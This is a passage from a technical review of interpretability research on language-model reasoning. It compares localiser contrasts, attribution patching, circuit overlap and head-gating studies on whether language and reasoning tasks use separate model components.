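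The logic subspace lies in the residual stream, where both sides agree that DAS can find a useful direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend working there because nothing can bypass it at a given position, and *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its own patching experiments partly for this reason. Makelov and colleagues also showed that particular heads write to their residual-stream direction, and that it closely matches the one to which later heads' attention is most sensitive. Kean and Boix-Adsera do not trace what writes to the logic subspace or reads from it.

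A learned direction can also mislead in the residual stream. In the table, it has a larger effect than the whole vector that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that for small changes the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole:

$$\text{effect of the whole}=\text{effect of the part}+\text{effect of the rest}$$

If part of a vector moves the output by 3 units and the whole vector moves it by 1, the rest must push it back by 2. The excess does not show that the part isolates a concept more cleanly. In a sentiment task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output had three times the effect of the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to objectives that keep rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained DAS to match the whole vector's effect, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

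By that standard, the MVS loss is one of the safer ones. It is lowest when the edited model reproduces the intact model's predictions, so it does not reward exaggerating them. But it also does not favour the model's usual route over a dormant one if both give the same answer. The search can choose any direction that makes the later layers output the correct digit, so it could find one that combines a little information about validity with a push towards "1" or "2".

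A patching experiment could check for this by inserting the logic component from a valid argument into an invalid one and comparing the effect with that of patching the whole vector at the same tokens. If the two effects matched, that would rule out an exaggerated effect, but a dormant route of the right strength could still produce a match, as it does in the tiny network. Finding the heads and MLPs that write the component, and those that read it, would be better evidence that the model uses it without intervention.

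## Neurons and circuits compared across language and reasoning tasks

Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for the parts of a model that one kind of task depends on, then checked which other tasks the model could still do without them. A more even-handed approach is to find the parts used for every task by the same method and compare them. If a model uses separate parts for language and for reasoning, two grammar tasks should depend on many of the same parts, while a grammar task and an arithmetic task should share few.

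### Localiser contrasts

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language network by scanning people while they read sentences and lists of nonwords, then selecting the areas that respond more to the sentences. Visual areas respond to both, so the comparison excludes them. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied this "localiser" to units in language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). A unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream after a given layer.

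Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, describe the procedure step by step. They run the model on a set of texts that require the ability and a set that does not, and average each unit's activity over the tokens of each text. Then they compute a t-value for every unit:

$$t=\frac{\bar a_P-\bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_P^2/n_P+s_N^2/n_N}}$$

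where $\bar a$ is the unit's mean activity over a set, $s^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of texts, and $P$ and $N$ stand for the sets with and without the ability. A unit that averages 0.6 on 100 sentences and 0.2 on 100 nonword lists, with a variance of 0.04 in each, has a t-value of about 14. The units with the highest values count as the network for that ability.

When AlKhamissi and colleagues set their language units to zero, the models got worse at language tasks, but the results for mathematical and social reasoning were mixed. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle question the language result. They point out that some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that even rounding these units badly damages a model. A localiser may select such units, and zeroing them would harm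 language along with everything else. Their point about zeroing is sound, but their point about selection is weaker when the localiser ranks units by t-value, because multiplying a unit's activity by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged.

Jamaa and colleagues tested the extension to reasoning in 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. For social reasoning, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. For mathematics, they compared addition and subtraction of numbers between 100 and 200 with the same operations on numbers from 1 to 20. They set the top 1% of units to zero and gave the models multiple-choice tests.

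Removing these units did not do significantly more damage than removing random ones. On a mathematics test, removing the 1% of units with the lowest t-values did more damage than removing either of those groups. On all three tests of social reasoning, removing the units from the mathematics contrast did more damage than removing those from the social contrast.

The effect of the lowest-ranked units is less odd than it looks, because a unit with a t-value of −14 responds to the contrast as distinctly as one with a value of 14, but in the opposite direction. The sign of a residual-stream coordinate is arbitrary, so these units are a poor control. The comparison with random units does not have this flaw, and it also gave a negative result.

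The failure has several possible causes. Each set has only ten stories, while a large model has hundreds of thousands of units, so many units will differ between the sets by chance. The mathematics contrast covers only addition and subtraction, but the tests include algebra and geometry. If the model represents an ability as a direction across many units, selecting units one at a time may also miss it.

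In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasoning about other people's mental states shares machinery with pragmatics, the process of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. To address the shortage of material, they had GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each condition, modelled on stories that had worked in brain-scanning studies. The contrasts cover false beliefs, the intentions behind remarks, economic games and moral responsibility. They also recorded activity at the last token before the answer instead of averaging over the text.

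With this larger set, they report causal evidence for units that support reasoning about mental states, which the earlier work had not clearly found. They also report suggestive evidence that pragmatics uses the same mechanisms.

Tsvilodub and colleagues' behavioural results support the same conclusion. Across 48 models, accuracy on mental-state tasks correlated with accuracy on pragmatics tasks at 0.68. This could be because better models do better at everything. To reduce this problem, they controlled for model size and type, and found that mental-state scores still predicted pragmatics scores better than two language benchmarks did. The comparison rules out linguistic skill as the whole explanation, but general ability could still explain the correlation.

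### Attribution patching

A localiser selects units for how they respond and tests their effect only afterwards. Attribution patching builds the effect into the selection. It starts from pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". Activation patching would need a separate run for every neuron. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once:

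$$\text{score}_i=(z_i-\tilde z_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ and $\tilde z_i$ are neuron $i$'s values on the original and the altered prompt, and $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and raising it by 1 would raise the preference for "are" by 0.2 logits. Its score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that responds to the plural but has no influence on the verb scores zero, and so does one that influences the verb but is equally active for both prompts.

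Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to the connections between attention heads and MLPs. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

A gradient describes only very small changes, however, and can mislead about larger ones. Suppose the preference rises by 2 for each unit of input until the input reaches 0.5, and is flat from there to 1. Moving the input from 0 to 1 changes the preference by 1. The gradient at 1 predicts no change at all, and the gradient at 0 predicts a change of 2. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

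$$s_{i\to j}=(h_i-\tilde h_i)^\top\;\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\nabla_{h_j}m\Big(\tilde x+\tfrac kT(x-\tilde x)\Big)$$

where $h_i$ and $\tilde h_i$ are the sender's outputs on the two prompts, $\nabla_{h_j}m$ is the gradient at the receiver, and $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the two prompts' input embeddings. In the example, five points give an average gradient of 1.2, which is much closer to the truth. Researchers then keep the connections with the largest scores, positive or negative.

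### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count what they share. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of parts in both circuits by the number in either:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two circuits of four connections each with one in common have seven connections between them, so their IoU is 1/7, or 0.14.

Cross-task faithfulness measures whether one task's circuit can do another task. Researchers run the sufficiency test for circuits on task A, but only task B's circuit keeps its activity from the clean prompt. The score is

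$$F=\frac{m_{\text{circuit}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the intact model's logit for "are" minus its logit for "is" equals 4 after "The keys on the cabinet" and −4 after "The key on the cabinet". If the difference is −2 when an arithmetic circuit takes its activations from the plural prompt and the rest of the model takes them from the singular one, then $F=(-2+4)/(4+4)=0.25$, and the model still favors "is". When the two original differences are equal and opposite, as they are here, $F$ must exceed 0.5 for the model to favor "are".

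The two measures can disagree because a single connection shared by two circuits may carry most of the effect or hardly any. IoU also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. If one circuit contains 0.7% of a model's connections and another contains 3%, their IoU cannot exceed about 0.24, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

### Ten tasks in models of up to 8 billion parameters

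Hanna and colleagues applied both measures to five tasks of formal competence and five of functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues drew this distinction between knowing a language's rules (formal) and using language in the world (functional). The formal tasks were making a verb agree with its subject, matching a pronoun's gender, choosing between "never" and "ever", naming the category that roses belong to, and forming the plural of an invented noun. The functional tasks were giving a country's capital, completing a year so that it was later than the one stated, naming the recipient of a gift, recalling which object was in which box, and recalling an object's colour.

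The study used five pretrained models without instruction tuning. For each task, it identified the smallest set of connections that reproduced at least 85% of the model's score.

The formal circuits did not overlap strongly, as they should have if formal competence had its own network. Their median IoU was 0.15, compared with 0.11 both between two functional circuits and between a formal and a functional one. The largest overlaps were between circuits for nearly identical kinds of task. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an IoU of 0.43, while those for the gift, box and colour tasks averaged 0.27.

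The functional tasks were all in English, so their circuits might have contained the circuits for formal tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured how much of each formal circuit the functional circuits covered, and found that the functional circuits did not contain the formal circuits as a whole. They also tested sums written only in symbols and a task of repeating random tokens. The circuits for these tasks had about the same low overlap with the formal circuits, 0.09 on average. The circuit for sums did not overlap especially strongly even with the circuit for comparing years.

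All the circuits shared a set of connections between MLPs, running from the first layers to the last, and every MLP belonged to every circuit. Excluding the shared connections reduced the circuits to half their size or less, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The function of this "MLP backbone" is unclear. It cannot just be an early stage that processes the input, because it runs through the whole depth of the model.

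Cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. When a circuit for one formal task was applied to another formal task, the median score was 0.11. The median among functional tasks was 0.14. When circuits were applied to tasks in the other group, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. Hanna and colleagues also clustered the tasks by which circuits could solve them, and the five formal tasks formed their own group.

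These scores are low even within a group. A circuit that reproduces 85% of its own task typically reproduces just over 10% of a related one. The formal tasks are similar in which circuits work on them, but each task mostly needs its own components.

### Forty-six tasks in larger models

The clearest evidence for separate parts comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The study splits functional competence into several kinds of reasoning, as the brain does, and uses more tasks and larger models. It tests six instruction-tuned models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. Of these, 8 test language, 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 test physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats), and 9 test social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition).

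They applied attribution patching to the MLP neurons and, for each task, kept the 0.1% that contributed most to the right answer (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). The average intersection over union was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two from different domains. For sets of equal size, this means two tasks share about 23% of their neurons within a domain and 6% across domains. Random sets of this size would share about 0.1%, so the overlap across domains is far above chance, though much smaller than the overlap within a domain.

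Clustering the tasks by overlap produced groups that nearly matched the four domains. Neurons for all four domains were most common in the same middle and late layers, and only language neurons were also common in early layers. Layer depth alone therefore does not separate the domains in these models.

Han and colleagues then tested how the neurons affected tasks other than the one used to find them. While the model worked on a target task, they replaced these neurons' values with the values they had under that task's altered prompt. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

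| Neurons replaced | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All task pairs | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. For language and formal reasoning, the results come close to a double dissociation. Replacing language neurons lowered performance on tasks in other domains by 0.5 points on average. Formal tasks make up 20 of those 38 tasks, so the average loss on them can hardly have exceeded one point, unless the replacement improved performance on the others. Replacing neurons from the other domains lowered performance on language tasks by 0.4 points, so replacing formal-reasoning neurons cannot have affected them much either. The language and formal-reasoning sets are also the same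 size, unlike the logic subspace and its complement.

The size of the losses depends on what replaces the neurons' values. Values from the altered prompt push the model towards a specific wrong answer, for instance by supplying information about 86 + 16 when the problem is 86 + 15, whereas average values only remove information. In Qwen2.5-32B, using averages instead reduced the loss within language from 19.6 points to 6.2 and the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 to 8.0, while losses across domains stayed below one point. The effects are therefore still selective, but the model can do most of each task without the neurons that matter most for that task.

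Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the much smaller GPT-2 to check whether the grouping came from the prompts. If shared wording produced the domains, they should appear in GPT-2 too. GPT-2 answered both prompts of a pair correctly in 77% of language items, but in only 3% to 9% of reasoning items. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with at least 3.5 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6.

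This control supports their interpretation but is not conclusive. GPT-2 gave the same answer to both prompts in most reasoning pairs, so there was little difference in behaviour for attribution patching to explain. The model also has only about 37,000 MLP neurons, and overlaps between sets of a few dozen neurons are noisy.

A second control compared the wording of the prompts. Four measures of similarity, from shared words to sentence embeddings, recovered the domains much less well than neuron overlap did. But these measures don't cover the answers, which are often numbers in arithmetic tasks, words such as "floats" in physical tasks, and verbs and nouns in grammar tasks. Han and colleagues also computed their scores only at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. So some of the selected neurons may prepare a type of output rather than carry out a type of reasoning.

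### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Kisako and colleagues designed their tasks with this problem in mind. They tested five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One task used three-term sums such as "2 * 1 + 3", which require an unstated intermediate result. Another used the same sums with both the question and the answer in words. In a third, the model only had to write an expression in words, such as "two times one plus three", without solving it. They compared these tasks with subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender and category membership, using EAP-IG and keeping the top 2.5% of connections for each task.

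These are faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B. Each row is a circuit and each column a task to which they applied it.

| Circuit found for | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |
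| Category membership | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The circuit for sums written in words solves sums written in digits as well as the digit circuit does, and the digit circuit solves sums in words nearly as well as the word circuit. The two tasks use different tokens for the numbers and the answers, so shared vocabulary cannot explain the match. This is good evidence that an arithmetic circuit does more than prepare digits for output.

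The comparison with spelling out is less clear. If the input determined the circuit, sums and spelling out should have similar circuits, because they use identical expressions. The circuit for digit sums reaches only 0.40 on spelling out, compared with 0.98 for that task's own circuit. But the spelling circuit reaches 0.48 on sums, or 80% of what the arithmetic circuit achieves, although spelling out requires no calculation. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the top 2.5% includes more connections than spelling out needs. When they instead used the smallest circuit that reproduced 85% of the task, the transfer to sums shrank. Some sharing is also expected because both tasks require moving the numbers to the last position.

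Arithmetic circuits do not help with grammatical agreement, but the agreement circuit scores 0.24 on sums, 40% of the arithmetic circuit's own score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three grammar and vocabulary circuits score between 0.17 and 0.34 on digit sums, compared with 0.58 for the arithmetic circuit. The corresponding scores are close to zero only in Gemma-2-2B. Kisako and colleagues describe the circuits as largely dissociated, which fits the transfer from arithmetic to grammar better than the transfer from grammar to arithmetic. Sums may depend partly on general connections that a grammar circuit also contains, such as those in the MLP backbone.

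They also tested two tasks with similar structure, where the domains might overlap. In "2 + 3 * 1", the multiplication forms a group inside the larger expression, much as "many students" does inside "many students study". They asked models for the first term to calculate in an expression, and for the head word of the lowest group in a sentence. In Qwen3-8B, the expression circuit scored 0.14 on sentences and the sentence circuit scored 0.18 on expressions, compared with 0.69 and 0.57 for each task's own circuit.

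So the models do not seem to use a common parser for these two questions. But the sentence task requires an explicit grammatical analysis, which a model may handle differently from the grammar it needs to read or write a sentence. The circuit for parsing expressions also scored only 0.24 on the sums themselves. Kisako and colleagues suspect that models may work out several terms at once, using memorised patterns or rules of thumb, instead of parsing the expression and calculating step by step.

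Scoring only the first token of the answer made some tasks too easy. For "6 + 2 * 5", the first token of the correct answer, "2 * 5", is "2". Even the agreement circuit scored 0.31 on this task. When Kisako and colleagues scored the whole answer, the agreement, pronoun and category circuits scored lower on this task, which made the separation clearer.

### Why the results differ

In all the studies, tasks as different as grammatical agreement and arithmetic depend on mostly different parts of the model. The studies differ on whether language tasks share a separate network and on how sharp its boundary is.

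| Study | Models | Parts compared | Parts selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaa and colleagues | 16, with 3 to 90 billion parameters | Residual-stream coordinates | Top 1% by t-value |
| Hanna and colleagues | 5, with 2 to 8 billion | Mainly connections | Smallest set that reproduces 85% of the score |
| Han and colleagues | 6, with 24 to 123 billion | MLP neurons | Top 0.1% by attribution |
| Kisako and colleagues | 5, with 1.7 to 8 billion | Connections | Mainly top 2.5% by attribution |

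The choice of tasks accounts for part of the disagreement. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural. Neurons that track this difference would produce overlap among all five, whether or not the model has a general language network. Only two of the five formal tasks in the study by Hanna and colleagues depend on it, and their remaining tasks have little in common. The nine arithmetic tasks in the larger study are also similar to one another, though that study finds that arithmetic and code share neurons too. Comparing only dissimilar tasks within each domain would show how much the similar ones raise the average overlap.

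"Functional competence" is also a mixed category. Recalling that Paris is the capital of France and recalling what is in box F may not share any mechanism, so low overlap among functional tasks is weak evidence about reasoning. Most of those five tasks require looking up or copying a fact rather than deriving it through unstated steps.

Han and colleagues found that the threshold has a large effect. Overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5% (14.1% against 10.2%). The losses follow a similar pattern. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 5% lowers scores by 43 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains. The most important neurons are specialised, while the much larger number with weaker effects serve several domains.

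This helps to reconcile the two studies. Hanna and colleagues wanted circuits that were sufficient for a task, so they had to include weaker contributors. When they repeated their analysis with single neurons, the circuits took up closer to a quarter of the model than a few percent. They also used "neurons" to mean the coordinates of each component's output, not the neurons inside an MLP. With circuits that large, one would not expect much difference in overlap. By contrast, the top 0.1% of neurons may be the most specialised part of a mechanism that is otherwise widely shared, and no one has shown that they are sufficient for a task.

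Causal measures separate the domains more sharply than overlap does. In the larger study, the ratio between the two conditions is about 4 for overlap and about 10 for lost accuracy. In the smaller study, the division between formal and functional tasks appears only in cross-task faithfulness. IoU gives a barely relevant connection the same weight as a crucial one, so causal measures better indicate whether two tasks share a mechanism.

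Model size seems the least likely explanation. Hanna and colleagues did not test models above 8 billion parameters because they required too much compute, but they chose tasks that their models performed well. Among the six larger models, separation does not grow with size. The ratio for overlap is highest (5.9) in a model with 32 billion parameters and lowest (3.5) in models with 24 and 70 billion.

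The comparison with the brain is also looser than the title of the larger study implies. Han and colleagues assign all formal reasoning to the Multiple Demand network, but Kean and colleagues found that syllogisms engage other areas. Han and colleagues acknowledge that brain imaging has not covered many of their tasks. Their explanation for the separation is that predicting the end of a detective novel, for example, may require logic, physics and an understanding of motives at the same time, and separate neurons would keep these computations from interfering with one another during training and use. This explanation does not depend on the match with the brain. It is plausible, but the experiments compare trained models and do not test how the separation arose.

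### Parts that every prediction uses

These studies all compare one kind of next-token prediction with another, so finding different neurons for grammatical agreement and arithmetic does not show that reasoning is separate from next-token prediction.

The methods are unlikely to find a part that serves prediction in general, because they measure differences in activity between inputs. If an MLP does the same thing after "keys" as after "key", attribution patching gives it a score of zero, even if the model could not write a sensible word without it. A localiser misses it for the same reason. Leaving the MLP out of the circuit does not lower the circuit's faithfulness score either, because everything outside the circuit still carries activity from a nearly identical prompt. A circuit is therefore sufficient only when the rest of the model is running normally.

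A more direct test would replace the activations of the formal-reasoning neurons with their averages and measure the damage to ordinary text, token by token. The closest evidence from Han and colleagues is a single example. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left for days in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model got the physics right but its answer contained grammatical errors. Zeroing the same share of physical-reasoning neurons instead produced a grammatical answer with incorrect physics.

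## Attention heads that carry out steps of an inference

Attention heads are easier to interpret than neurons, which can matter for an arithmetic task without anyone knowing what they contribute. Researchers can see which positions a head reads from and test what information it retrieves. In the small transformer that finds paths in trees, they used this to identify heads that each move one edge up the tree. Some researchers have since found equally recognisable steps in large language models, while others argue that these models often get their answers in a less orderly way.

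### Three stages for an abstract pattern

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models patterns made of random tokens. A prompt might contain the examples "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", then the incomplete line "ks ixe". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under the other pattern they used, ABB, the answer would be "ixe". Random tokens have no useful associations, so the model has to infer the pattern from where tokens repeat. Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of the answers right.

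They propose that attention heads do this in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn tokens into variables. At the second "iac", such a head finds the first "iac" because the two tokens match. It then brings back mainly the position of that token within the example, not its identity. The result means roughly "same as the first item", which serves as the variable A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the last item of each example and predict that the next variable is also A.
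3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that fills role A in the incomplete line, "ks", and raise its score.

The main evidence comes from activation patching with pairs of prompts like these:

| Pattern | First example | Second example | Incomplete line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

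Each example ends in the same token in both prompts, but that token is A in one and B in the other. The answers are also the same. Suppose one copies the output of a head at the end of the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries the coming word, the answer should stay "ks". If it carries the variable B, the answer should change to "ixe", the second item of the ABA prompt's last line. The score for each head is

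$$s=(z^*_{\text{ixe}}-z^*_{\text{ks}})-(z_{\text{ixe}}-z_{\text{ks}})$$

where $z$ is a token's logit before patching and $z^*$ its logit afterwards. If "ks" leads by 3 before patching and "ixe" leads by 1 afterwards, the score is 4.

Yang and colleagues found a small number of heads in the middle layers with clearly positive scores. These heads therefore carry something that helps to determine the next token but is distinct from it. The same conclusion does not follow for the logic subspace that Kean and Boix-Adsera found, because in their task the verdict and the digit always went together. In a second pair of prompts, Yang and colleagues kept the pattern and swapped the tokens in the last line. The effect then came from different heads in later layers, as expected if those heads retrieve the word itself.

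They then removed the highest-scoring heads one by one, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for each of the three types. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the heads to get the same result. Matching the layers is a good precaution, but choosing the lowest-scoring heads makes the contrast larger than a random choice from those layers would.

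The outputs of the first two types of head mostly reflect the abstract variable but also retain some information about the particular token. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on a problem's subject matter.

The symbolic induction heads are also distinct from the ordinary induction heads found in earlier work, which find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Across all heads, the scores for the two types have a correlation of only 0.13. The symbolic induction score has a correlation of 0.82 with the score for heads that produce "function vectors", which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. But both scores come from the ABA and ABB prompts, so this correlation does not show that the same heads also infer other tasks from examples, such as giving antonyms.

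The extended version of the work covers 13 models from four families and adds analogies between letter strings and between words. Yang and colleagues report robust evidence for the three stages in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, and less clear evidence in GPT-2.

### Choosing premises and rules

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies deductions that a model writes out over several steps, whereas an ABA pattern takes one short inference. Each prompt lists facts such as "L is true" and rules such as "If L then B" and "If B then V", then asks whether V is true. Following worked examples in the prompt, the model writes one line per step, giving the premises it uses, the rule's number, and the new fact.

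To decide which tokens to study, they had four models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families read correct solutions and recorded the probability of each token. Most of the tokens with a probability below 0.8 belonged to one of three components:

- premise selection, the choice of a known fact to use next
- premise selection termination, the choice between adding another premise and stopping
- rule selection, the choice of a rule that the selected premises satisfy

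A suitable premise must be a fact that the model has already established, and it must satisfy the condition of some rule. It must also fit the search order in the worked examples, which may explore all nearby facts first or follow one chain to its end.

This way of choosing components leaves out the step that a logician would call deduction. Once the model has written that it will apply "If L then B" to L, it writes "B" with high confidence, so Nguyen and colleagues did not look for the heads responsible. The three components cover only the search for an inference to make. Also, a continuation may have a low probability because several are valid rather than because the choice is hard.

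For each component, they made pairs of prompts that differ in whatever should determine the choice. To study premise selection, for example, they changed one fact from Q to K, so that the model should select K instead of Q. They then ran the model on the changed prompt, restored one head's output from the original prompt, and measured how far the original choice recovered:

$$\text{AIE}_{\ell j}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[P\big(t_i\mid\tilde p_i,\ a_{\ell j}\leftarrow a_{\ell j}(p_i)\big)-P\big(t_i\mid\tilde p_i\big)\Big]$$

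AIE stands for average indirect effect. Here $p_i$ is the original prompt, $\tilde p_i$ the changed one, $t_i$ the correct token for the original prompt, and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$. If restoring a head raises the probability of "Q" from 0.1 to 0.4, the head scores 0.3 on that pair of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues restored heads at the changed fact or rule to find those that read it, and separately at the token just before the choice to find those that determine it.

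Heads that read information were concentrated in earlier layers than heads that decide. Among the deciding heads, those that match rule conditions to known facts came first, then those that implement the search order, then those that select premises and rules, and last those that determine when to stop. Rule selection depended on very few heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only one head had a score above 0.3.

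Many heads contribute to more than one step. Three heads in layers 10 and 11 of the Llama model read facts, rules and rule conditions, and one head in layer 17 contributes to several decisions. The Qwen models share heads mainly among the decisions. So although the components are distinct steps of the task, they do not each have their own set of heads.

Removing the top heads for all three components, about 3% of all heads, reduced the accuracy of individual steps to nearly zero in every model. Removing random heads did much less damage. On two established tests of deduction, Phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6% with two possible answers and 29.2% with three, roughly what guessing would give. Nguyen and colleagues say the damaged models keep the format of a deduction but lose its substance. In this respect, the result resembles a separation of inference from text continuation.

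The separation is less clear outside logic. On the MMLU knowledge test, removing the heads for one component lowered performance no more than removing random heads, but removing all three sets together lowered it considerably more. Answering knowledge questions may involve some deduction, or the heads may have a more general function. Every premise and rule number in these deductions is already in the prompt, so the model has to find the right item and copy it. A useful control would keep the notation but ask the model only to look something up, such as the condition of rule 4. If removing the heads impaired this too, their function would be to find items in a prompt.

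The study also leaves out the MLP layers, on the grounds that attention routes information and MLPs mainly store facts. This division is too simple for a rule such as "If L and I then F", where the model has to compute whether both conditions hold. One head can bring in information about L and another about I, and an MLP can then combine them. The measured connections between heads don't rule this out, because the effect of changing an early head may pass through several MLPs before it reaches a later head. The study therefore shows which heads the deductions need, but some of the inference may take place in the MLPs between them.

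### Different sets of heads for the same task

Both studies score heads one at a time, which can miss a head whose work another head takes over. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead adjust all the heads of a model together. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, keep the model's own weights fixed, and train the gates to make the correct text as likely as possible:

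$$\mathcal L(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)-\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell h})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the correct text, $G_{\ell h}$ the gate of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $\sigma^{-1}$ the inverse of the sigmoid function, with its extreme values cut off. The second term is a gentle push that opens the gates when $\lambda$ is positive and closes them when it is negative. They fit the gates once with each sign. A head whose gate stays open under both pushes facilitates the task, and one whose gate stays closed under both interferes with it. If the gate simply follows the push, the head is irrelevant. The open gates under the closing push mark a small set of heads that suffices for the task, as long as the MLPs remain intact.

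Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each task, from different random starting points. The table gives the share of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that facilitated a task (with a score of at least 0.5) in every run and in at least one run.

| Task | Every run | At least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

So many different sets of heads can do the syntax task, and very few heads belong to all of them. Some heads help in one set and interfere in another. It makes little sense to ask which heads perform such a task, because the answer depends on which others are active. However, the "at least one run" column may exaggerate the variety, because it includes heads that were selected in only a single noisy run.

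Mathematics depends on a larger and more stable set of heads, which Nam and colleagues attribute to the need for several hidden steps of computation. But the gates had to preserve whole written solutions, which contain English prose and mathematical notation as well as calculations. Some of the heads that mathematics always needs may therefore process the prose and notation rather than the calculations.

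They also checked the heads from the three-stage account in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Heads that patching had identified as symbol abstraction, symbolic induction or retrieval heads facilitated the ABA and ABB tasks far more than other heads did. For each head they took the highest score from 20 runs, so the result shows that these heads belong to some sufficient set, but other sufficient sets may not include them.

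In another experiment, they trained the gates to make the model fail at a task when the prompt demonstrated it with ten examples, but still succeed when the prompt described it in words and gave one example. They then tested the gates on tasks not used in training. When the task was to turn singular nouns into plurals, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with ten examples and from 98% to 21% with the description. When they trained the gates to do the reverse, the model failed completely with the description but still reached 92% accuracy with ten examples. Some of the heads the model uses to work out a task from examples are therefore not needed to follow a description. Since the pattern and deduction prompts both teach the task by example, some of the heads found with those prompts may help the model work out the task and not carry out the inference itself.

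### Content and structure in everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models two-choice questions about situations in which content is hard to ignore. One item reads: "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is BLANK Ali." The right answer is "North of", whichever way Ali faces.

Both groups did better when the object was a city than when it was a painting, although the logic is the same. In a follow-up, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on a table gets colder when someone turns on the stove, but fewer than 1% said the same about stew. Gemma-4-12B, the model whose answers best matched people's, got 61% of the main questions right, compared with 71% for people.

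To find the heads responsible, the researchers made two kinds of changes to each question. An abstraction contrast changes the relation, such as "North of" to "South of", and therefore the right answer. A content contrast changes something that shouldn't matter, such as "painting" to "mountain". They copied each head's output from the changed question into the original one and measured how much the preference for the right answer fell. A head counts as abstraction-sensitive if the abstraction contrast has the larger effect, and as content-sensitive if the content contrast does.

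Studdiford and Lupyan found both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive attention heads in language models. Setting the most content-sensitive heads to zero quickly reduced the match between a model's answers and people's, while removing the most abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random ones. The pattern held across 15 models. They conclude that everyday reasoning in models, and probably in people, relies heavily on pattern matching.

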